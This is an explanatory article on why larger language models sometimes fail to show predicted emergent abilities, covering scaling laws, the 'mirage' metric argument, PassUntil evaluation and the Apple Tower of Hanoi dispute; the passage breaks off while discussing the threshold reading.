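# When larger language models do not show the abilities predicted of them: how researchers interpret the failure

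## Emergent abilities, and how their arrival is predicted

Large language models are the computer programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They tend to improve as developers make them bigger and train them on more text, and some abilities, which researchers call emergent, have appeared only in the bigger models. People therefore often predict that the next, larger model will gain an ability that its predecessors lacked. Sometimes the ability is missing, arrives late, or is weaker than forecast, and researchers disagree about why. Some suspect a problem with the test. Others think that the model is still too small, that something went wrong in training it, or that making models larger is no longer enough. To judge between these explanations, one has to know what people predicted and on what grounds.

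### Models, loss and scale

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The parameters start out random, and during training an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts, so a new model's abilities are "discovered, not designed", as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, writes in its explainer on emergence.

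This long first stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Developers usually follow it with post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. OpenAI pretrained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then tuned it with human feedback, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

The usual yardstick for pretraining is the loss, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token of text it was not trained on. Chang, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, writes it in a form equivalent to this one:

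L = −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model assigned to token wᵢ given the tokens before it. A lower loss is better, and a model that assigned every token in the text a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. The exponential of the loss is called the perplexity. A loss of 2.19 means a perplexity of about 8.9, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens.

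Scale is the size of the training effort, measured by the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D, and the training compute C, which is counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The three are related by the approximation C ≈ 6ND. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, uses this approximation to work out how best to divide a compute budget between parameters and data.

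A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from scale. In its simplest form it reads:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

The loss cannot fall below E, however long the training, because some uncertainty about the next word lies in the text itself. A and α are positive constants that researchers estimate from finished runs. A graph of the loss minus E against compute, with both axes logarithmic, is roughly a straight line with slope −α.

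Real coefficients give a feel for the size of the effect. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* splits the reducible part of the loss into a term for parameters and a term for data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits that formula to runs on C4, a large collection of web text, with the same exponent for both terms:

L(N, D) = 1.87 + 521/N^0.353 + 1,488/D^0.353

When the exponents are equal, the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and data makes the two terms equal. Substituting C = 6ND then gives L(C) ≈ 1.87 + 2,415 · C^(−0.176). At 10^22 FLOP, the predicted loss is 1.87 + 0.32 = 2.19. Using 100 times more compute lowers it to 1.87 + 0.14 = 2.01, and another 100-fold increase lowers it only to 1.93.

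These are small gains for enormous increases in cost. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about the small exponents found in language models generally. It treats the law as a local empirical model because the slope can differ between training regimes. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the law became influential because it holds over many orders of magnitude, so developers can use small, cheap models to forecast the loss of a very expensive one.

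### What makes an ability emergent

We cannot tell from a loss of 2.01 whether a model can add. Loss changes smoothly with scale, but scores on downstream tasks, the tasks people want models to do, do not always follow it. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases where they do not. They call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, which they say means that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays at the level of guessing and then rises.

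Arithmetic is their best-known example. BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, includes one on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. Each prompt contained two solved examples followed by a problem for the model to answer. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, until the score jumped at about 2·10^22 FLOP, in the model with 13 billion parameters. By the approximation above, that model was trained on some 300 billion tokens. In Google's LaMDA family, the same jump came at 68 billion parameters and about 10^23 FLOP, roughly five times the compute. Addition and subtraction with four or five digits appeared in GPT-3 only at 3.1·10^23 FLOP and 175 billion parameters.

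The gap between GPT-3 and LaMDA matters for prediction. Wei and colleagues stress that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while Google's later PaLM performed better than chance with 62 billion parameters and less compute. Better data or changes in architecture may explain PaLM's better performance.

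CSET points out that the definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although the paper relies on both. In *Emergence*, a survey that runs from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines emergence by novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. He lists unpredictability among the features people associate with emergence, but holds that nobody has established whether it is necessary or sufficient for novelty. An ability can therefore be new at a certain scale and still be predictable. Some researchers go further and argue that the sharp jumps come from how the tests are scored.

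### Grounds for expecting an ability

The 2022 definition of emergent abilities rules out only one way of predicting them, which is to extrapolate from smaller models' scores on the same ability. Those scores are near zero, so extrapolating from them gives another near-zero score. People who expect a new ability rely on other grounds, which vary a good deal in quality, and their predictions can fail.

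The weakest basis for predicting an emergent ability is analogy. Earlier models improved abruptly at arithmetic and exam questions, so the next one may improve abruptly at something else. Wei and colleagues call the tasks that models cannot yet do prime candidates for future emergence. But an analogy does not indicate when an ability will appear or at what model size. It also relies on the successes in their survey, which lists dozens of other BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance.

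A stronger method forecasts the loss and the score from smaller runs. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor on the loss to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it predicted the final loss with high accuracy. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems in the HumanEval test. It fitted an approximate power law to models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, in which the average of −log(pass rate) shrinks as α·C^(−k), where C is training compute. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. OpenAI published the results for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's performance was very close to the forecast. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

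This is impressive, but OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model in it could solve at least once, given enough attempts, so even the small models already had some of the ability. The method can't predict an ability that the small models lack entirely, because there is no pass rate above zero to extrapolate from.

Marin, a project that builds language models in the open, partly avoids this problem. *About Delphi* describes a family of its models trained by one recipe, the largest with 10^23 FLOP. The team published a forecast of that model's final loss in advance, based on runs that used 300 times less compute, and was right to within 0.2%. To forecast test scores, the team first predicts a "soft" measure, such as the probability the model gives to the right answer, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert it into a "hard" one, such as the share of correct answers. Below about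 10^21 FLOP, the hard measures stay near chance while the probabilities improve steadily, so the soft measure can show progress that the scores miss. However, the curve is based on results from other models. If no existing model has the ability, those results cover only the flat part of the curve and can't be used to determine where it will rise.

For abilities like that, forecasters have only expert judgement, which has a mixed record. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, has run contests, with real money at stake, to forecast the future scores of language models. CSET reports that the 2021 forecasts greatly underestimated the 2022 results, but that the forecasts made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

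How much a failure matters depends on how well founded the forecast was. Researchers have something definite to explain when a registered numerical prediction from a well-tested curve misses, but perhaps very little when they had only hoped for an ability by analogy. Wei and colleagues warned from the start that hardware might stop models from growing further before some abilities appear. They also warned that other abilities may never emerge, such as those needed for tasks far removed from anything in even a very large training set, and that an ability can emerge and then level off below the standard people want.

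### Four kinds of failure

"The ability did not appear" covers at least four different outcomes.

Performance may not rise at all as models grow. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models answer truthfully or repeat common falsehoods, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size. The questions were selected to defeat GPT-3, which somewhat weakens the result. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, later scored more than 20% above chance.

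Performance may not rise above chance until models are very large. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given one example, even at their largest sizes, up to about 5·10^23 FLOP. PaLM rose above chance at 2.5·10^24 FLOP and 540 billion parameters.

The rise may come on time and be smaller than expected, as with GPT-4 on the easiest HumanEval problems.

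Scores on a task may also fall as models grow. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks where this happens. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on one of them, Hindsight Neglect, and found that GPT-4's score reversed the downward trend.

Any of these labels can change with the next model. Models showed no rise on Word in Context before PaLM, and their decline on Hindsight Neglect ended with GPT-4.

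### What has to hold for a prediction to come true

Behind the statement "the next model will be able to do this" stand five assumptions:

1. The pretraining loss falls as forecast.
2. A loss that low brings the ability.
3. The developers carried out the training run properly.
4. The testers brought out what the model can do, a step known as elicitation.
5. The test registers the ability.

Loss forecasts have the best record of the five, but they are less reliable than the GPT-4 and Delphi results suggest. A formula can fit past runs closely and still predict larger ones poorly. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, reanalyzed the data behind the Chinchilla study. Its formula described the runs well, including the largest, when it was fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to runs that used less compute, it was noticeably worse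 at predicting runs with up to 50 times more, and the error grew with the gap in compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey of the field that found scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable.

Predicting ability from loss is more contested. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) trained small models, some on repeated text and some on paraphrases, and found that their benchmark results fell on a single curve when plotted against validation loss. This suggests that loss alone is enough to predict performance, however the model was trained. But one of the benchmark measures was a kind of loss, computed on the text of the test, which is easier to predict than the share of correct answers. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) objects that averaging loss over all tokens hides changes in particular ones, and that no simple family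 of curves fits every task.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains that a model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probability it gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. If the probability of the right answer rises from 20% to 30% while that of one wrong answer rises to 40%, the model has improved at predicting the right answer but still gets the question wrong.

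Scaling laws have a built-in assumption that is easy to overlook, which is that the model was trained well. OpenAI writes that power laws describe the loss of "properly-trained" models. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) shows how this assumption enters the mathematics. When several runs used the same compute, the curve is fitted only to the one with the lowest loss. The curve therefore describes good runs, and a badly configured run will have a higher loss than it predicts.

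Generations of models can share this kind of flaw. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla study later found that roughly 20 was best for a fixed amount of training compute. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute and four times as much data.

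The same model can fail or succeed depending on elicitation, meaning how people use it. Asking a model to "think step by step" can make it much better at mathematics with no further training, and researchers discovered this only after building the models. CSET concludes that evaluations can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Even a well-prompted model may still fail a test that gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit.

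### Which assumption to blame

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argues that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction also requires other theory, including the theory of the instruments. If the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis and the other theory together contain at least one error, but not where it is. In symbols, if A₁ to A₅ together imply P, and P is false, then at least one of A₁ to A₅ is false.

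Duhem compares the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer an ailment from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel. Builders of large models are mostly in the doctor's position. Wei and colleagues remark that no one has separately tested each difference between the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM and the earlier models it outperformed, because doing so would take too much computation.

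Duhem confined his point to physics, but later philosophers extended it to every field. *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts this history and gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, they again proposed an unknown planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

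AI researchers faced a small version of the same problem with the Word in Context benchmark. After GPT-3 failed on it, its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded without any such change because it was larger, so the original diagnosis, though reasonable, had identified the wrong assumption.

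Some diagnoses are still better than others. Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* distinguishes what is logically possible from what is reasonable, and quotes Duhem in support. How much blame an assumption deserves depends on how doubtful it was beforehand. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the training run was flawed and a 5% chance of error in each of the other four assumptions, that these chances are independent, and that any one error is enough to make the prediction fail. The prediction then fails with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or about 35%. Once it has failed, the chance that the run was flawed rises to 0.20/0.35, or about 57%, and the chance of error in each of the other assumptions rises to about 14%. A second observer who trusts the engineers and distrusts the test can start with different probabilities and blame the test for the same result.

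Researchers disagree about why a predicted ability fails to appear, and their explanations fall into four readings. On the artefact reading, the problem is in the testing. The testers may not have brought the ability out, the test may not have registered it, or the expected jump may have been a product of the scoring and should never have been predicted. On the threshold reading, the test result is correct, but the model's loss was not yet low enough, and the ability will appear with a larger model or a lower loss. On the setback reading, this particular training run was flawed, and a sound run at the same scale would have produced the ability.

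The limit reading is that more scale of the same kind will not produce the ability, or not at an acceptable cost. Its supporters may doubt that the loss will keep falling at an affordable cost, or that a lower loss would produce this ability at all. They can agree with supporters of the threshold reading on every measurement of the model that failed. The two sides disagree about whether a larger model would have the ability, and in most cases nobody has trained that model yet.

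## The view that the test missed the ability, or that no jump was due

The artefact reading covers two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that the new model did improve but the score didn't reflect it, in which case a better measurement of the same model should reveal the improvement. The other is that nobody had good reason to expect a jump, because the earlier jumps behind the forecast came from the way researchers scored their tests. If so, a better measurement will show steady progress throughout, and we can learn very little about the model from the missing jump.

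Both claims rest on the same arithmetic.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, three computer scientists at Stanford, start from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss on the tokens of a correct answer falls smoothly as (N/c)^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are positive constants. Loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the probability that the model gets any one token right is:

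p = exp(−(N/c)^(−α))

This rises gradually towards 1 as the model grows. Many tests, however, give a point only for an exact match, in which every token of the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability p independently of the others, then:

exact-match score ≈ p^L

For an answer of 30 tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Exact-match score | Expected number of wrong tokens |
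|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.223 | 0.1% | 6 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 4% | 3 |
| 95% | 0.051 | 21% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 74% | 0.3 |

Raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 90% halves the number of errors, but the score stays near zero. Halving the errors again adds 17 points. Each time the loss per token halves, the new score is the square root of the old one, so four successive halvings would take a model family that began in the top row to 3.5%, 19%, 43% and 66%. On a graph, it would look as if the models could not do the task and then learned it.

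A metric that gives partial credit produces no such jump. Token edit distance counts the additions, deletions and replacements of tokens needed to correct an answer. Its expected value, shown in the last column of the table, is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls steadily as p rises. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* gives the example of 100 plus 278, where 376 is a much better answer than −9.34 but both score zero on exact match.

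The formula also implies that longer answers delay the rise. To reach a score of 50%, the loss per token must fall to 0.69/L, which is 0.14 for a five-token answer and 0.023 for a 30-token one. This may partly explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for longer ones.

Multiple-choice tests distort progress differently. The model gets a point only if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the general case, in which a hidden score z = a·log s + b rises gradually with scale s, but the test measures only whether z has passed a threshold. The result therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at a single scale.

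The same arithmetic can hide progress in models that are already good. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate how many steps in a row a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model has an even chance of finishing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. At 99% per step, that is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, and an observer might well conclude that scaling had stopped helping, even though the model could now finish tasks ten times as long.

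Real tokens are not independent of one another, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula gives the general shape of the curve, but its exact values are unreliable.

### Three tests of the idea

Schaeffer and colleagues first re-examined GPT-3's arithmetic. They could query four versions of the model, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two solved examples, each model had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit ones. The models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved steadily with model size when scored by token edit distance. The team then generated more test problems and found that even the small models did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L predicts.

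Four models are limited evidence that a curve is smooth, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. That gap probably contributed to the jump, since models of intermediate size would have shown part of the rise. Anyone who expected the next model to improve as abruptly as GPT-3 had was extrapolating from a 26-fold increase in size. A successor only a few times larger would have improved much less, even if nothing had gone wrong.

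For the second test, the team surveyed the metrics in BIG-Bench. If the jumps were a property of the abilities, they should appear under any reasonable metric. The team calculated an "emergence score" for combinations of task, metric and model family, which compares the overall change in performance with the typical change from one model size to the next. At most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, only 4 of the 39 metrics showed jumps, and two of those, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Google's LaMDA models had jumped on some tasks under multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when the team rescored those tasks with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

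The 92% is less striking if many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics anyway, and the survey of metrics doesn't establish how many do. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the debate, adds that a combination counted only if its emergence score exceeded 100, a cut-off it considers stringent. It also rejects the claim that emergent abilities "evaporate" under other metrics.

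In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create jumps in models that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off rose sharply for some cut-offs. Other networks got steadily better at classifying handwritten characters one at a time, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying several in a row correctly.

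This is good evidence that a metric can produce a jump, but not that metrics produced all the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less guarded when he spoke to Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the university, and attributed the mirage entirely to the choice of metric.

### What a score of zero means

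Schaeffer and colleagues also blame small tests. A test with 100 problems can't reliably distinguish a success rate of zero from one well below 1%. If a model's true success rate is 0.1% and it tries each problem once, the chance that it fails all 100 is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A tenfold improvement, from 0.01% to 0.1%, would therefore usually go unnoticed.

A score of zero is compatible with anything from complete incompetence to being fairly close to success. If a model fails all n attempts, the highest success rate q still compatible with this at the 95% level satisfies (1 − q)^n = 0.05, which gives q ≈ 3/n, or about 3% for 100 attempts. With 30-token answers, a model that scores 3% is already getting about 89% of its tokens right.

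The obvious remedy is to let the model try many more times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, with a method they call PassUntil. The model keeps producing answers to a problem until one or two pass or it reaches a cap, for example 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts.

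They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. The small models had success rates on the order of one in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size. On several tasks they followed exp(−c·N^(−α)), the formula that follows from combining a power law for the loss with exact-match scoring. One of these tasks was Emoji Movie, which researchers had cited as a typical example of an emergent ability.

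Hu and colleagues then used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the performance of the largest. On the HumanEval programming problems, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. This was the best of their four results. In relative terms, their forecast for the second series on HumanEval was about 3% too high, and their forecast for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next one down, so these results don't show whether the method can forecast across the much bigger steps that developers care about.

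PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Very rare successes can be luck, so the team removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", from Emoji Movie. The method can show an early trend, but a model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts can't do the task in any ordinary sense.

Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, performance accelerated faster than the scaling formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models failed even with 100,000 attempts. The acceleration counts against the artefact reading, because the team proved that if each step of a problem follows the formula, the success rate for the whole chain grows more slowly than the formula. Having to get many steps right therefore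 can't explain the acceleration. The team suggests that a larger model may contain several mechanisms for solving the same task, with a better one taking over as the model grows, but tested this only loosely.

### Why multiple-choice scores drift away from loss

Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues returned to multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They examined five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed each question through the calculation that turns a probability into a score.

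The calculation starts with the log-probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it might have written. It then rescales the probabilities of the listed options alone so that they add up to one, and awards a point if the correct option has the highest probability. At each stage, the team measured how closely the result for each question correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions at the first stage, but for only about 40% after the rescaling. Converting the results to right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

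The score is hard to predict because it also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong options. With four choices, a model that gives the correct one a probability of 40% earns the point if the rest is spread evenly, but not if it all goes to one wrong option. The outcome is certain only when the correct option has more than half the total. As models grow, they tend to give more probability to both the correct and the wrong options, perhaps because they get better at recognising plausible answers. For a given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude.

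These fluctuations don't cancel out, even over a large benchmark. Moving probability from one wrong option to another can lose the model a point or leave its score unchanged, depending on how close each option's probability was to that of the correct one. Forecasting the score would therefore require forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. The team thought this might be possible but didn't show that it works.

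These results partly support the artefact reading, because they show how a model can get better at predicting correct answers while its benchmark score barely improves. But they also complicate it, because they show that a smooth metric isn't necessarily a predictable one. LaMDA's jumps had disappeared in 2023 when performance was measured with the Brier score. That score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options, though, and using it instead of accuracy did not restore the close relationship with compute.

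### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported a failure that critics promptly blamed on the test. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

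The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The team took 25 samples per model at each difficulty level, and allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens. Beyond a certain difficulty, every reasoning model's accuracy collapsed to nearly zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight, which takes 255. Near the point of collapse, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

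*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made two main objections. The more damaging one was that Apple had marked models down for failing to solve impossible River Crossing puzzles. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three.

The other objection was about answer length. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for a full solution with 12 disks but not with 13. Some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials for reliable statistics.

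Length can't explain the collapse at eight disks, since 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, and suggests that the models misjudge how much space they have. But a model that stops early to save space leaves its answer unfinished, whereas these models were making wrong moves. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. They dropped the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They reply to the point about the program that standard code for these puzzles is probably in the training data, so reproducing it is weak evidence of reasoning. That seems fair, though it also means that the models can produce the method.

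Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per puzzle. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model could take 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple had used for three pairs, a puzzle on which the models Apple tested had already failed. Four or five pairs with a boat for three remained hard. The critics were therefore largely right about River Crossing but mostly wrong about the Tower of Hanoi.

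The remaining question is why the models fail at eight disks. Sinha and colleagues point out that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they make a mistake, and argue that they fail at carrying out the plan rather than working it out. The formula p^L seems to suit this explanation, since a small chance of error on each move adds up over a long solution, but a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. If a model solves 31-move puzzles 95% of the time, it should solve 255-move puzzles about 66% of the time, and Claude almost never did.

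Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that such data are poorly fitted by assuming that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate. They propose that a model's attention to the relevant tokens is always slightly off, that these small deviations build up together over a long task, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy would then stay close to 100% on short tasks and fall on longer ones. They tested their formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. One task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi in which the prompt supplied a simple rule for every move. Accuracy collapsed as it had in Apple's tests, and the formula fitted the collapse well.

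The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to use one particular procedure. The researchers also adjust two of the formula's parameters for each model and task, so a good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Still, the formula shows that a sudden collapse can come from accumulated small errors, without any failure to understand the puzzle. Whether this counts as a failure of reasoning depends partly on how the term is defined. Apple's complaint was that the models can't execute a procedure reliably, and these results support that complaint.

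A more basic problem with using this dispute to study scale is that Apple varied the difficulty of the puzzles, not the size of the models. Its graphs show where particular models failed as the number of disks grew, but not whether a larger model would have failed in the same place.

Sinha and colleagues compared models of different sizes, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, in two open families, Qwen3 and Gemma3. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then one word per turn, and asked it to keep a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, so a one-step test would have shown almost no benefit from larger size. Over many steps, the larger models kept the total correct for considerably longer, although even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

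### Objections to the artefact reading

Critics of the mirage argument often say that the smooth metric measures something nobody needs. According to Quanta Magazine, Wei has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues more generally that people adopt a model because it is useful, and that usefulness tends to follow the abrupt metric. Researchers may also be finding the smooth metric only after they know which ability emerged.

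How much this objection matters depends on the task. A translation with one wrong word is still useful, but a bank transfer needs every digit to be right. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric depends on human preferences, and that they know of no studies on whether people judge quality in an all-or-nothing way. Even where only exact answers count, part of their case holds, because progress that is useless today can still be evidence that the exact score is likely to rise later. But someone who needs exact answers now still can't rely on the model for them, even if it has improved in ways the score doesn't show.

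A second difficulty is that some jumps occur on tasks with no partial credit to give. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that abilities also emerge on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose a label. Schaeffer and colleagues can answer that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold, and that the Brier score smoothed out LaMDA's jumps on such tasks. That answer is incomplete because a threshold makes the result on a single question flip abruptly, but a benchmark averages many questions. If they flip at different scales, the average rises gradually. The benchmark jumps only if many questions flip at about the same scale, and the threshold alone doesn't explain why they would. Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that jumps remain even on one-step tasks and with continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*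 (2024) reports that on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval, the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer showed the same emergent improvement as accuracy once the pretraining loss fell below a certain point.

The most important objection for forecasting is that re-scoring old results doesn't show when the useful score will rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argued in Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. In principle, a forecast of p can be converted into a forecast of the score using p^L, but the conversion magnifies errors. With 30-token answers, a forecast of 97% per token implies a score of 40%, and a forecast of 98% implies 55%. PassUntil and Marin's conversion of soft measures into hard ones both try to improve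 on this and have had some success, but only where smaller or existing models already show some of the ability.

The two claims in the artefact reading therefore need different support when a predicted ability fails to appear. To show that the score hid an improvement, researchers have to find that improvement in the same model's probabilities, partial answers or success rate over many attempts. The claim that no jump was due needs no such evidence, but it applies only to forecasts based on earlier jumps, not to forecasts of a particular score derived from a fitted curve.

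## The view that the model had not yet reached the threshold

Word in Context is the standard example of a failure that scaling later fixed. GPT-3 failed this test of word meanings, and its developers attributed this to its architecture or training objective, but PaLM later passed with the same left-to-right design. GPT-3 did slightly better with several solved examples than with one, reaching about 55% on the development set, where guessing gives 50%. Wei and colleagues note, however, that this lead over guessing did not seem to come from scale and did not carry over to the test set.

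Google trained versions of PaLM with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, 780 billion. The smaller one used about as much compute as GPT-3, the larger one used almost nine times as much, and only the larger one beat chance. The two differed in little but size, so this is good evidence that GPT-3 was too small. It doesn't rule out the remedy GPT-3's developers proposed, a model that reads in both directions, which might have beaten chance with less compute.

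Researchers also have general reasons to expect thresholds on some tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that the number of layers a network needs may grow at least in proportion to the number of sequential steps a problem requires. A model that answers factual questions from memory needs enough parameters to hold the facts.

### How often larger models caught up

Word in Context is well known because models eventually succeeded at it. To judge how much to expect from the next model, we also need to consider the tasks on which larger models have not improved.

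In an appendix, Wei and colleagues sort the BIG-Bench tasks by how scores changed with scale. On 87 tasks, every model before PaLM had performed at about chance. PaLM beat chance on 42 of them, but its 62-billion-parameter version could already do 14 of those with less compute than GPT-3. Greater size might therefore explain the success on at most 28 tasks, about a third of the 87. PaLM's largest version used eight times as much compute as GPT-3. In 2022, a forecaster would have had a poor basis for confidence that another eightfold increase would raise scores on any particular task on the list above chance.

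Every model in the survey failed the other 45 tasks. These include finding checkmate in one move, solving sudokus, recognising handwritten digits drawn with text characters, and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. Models have since solved many of these problems, but often in ways that give little support to the threshold view.

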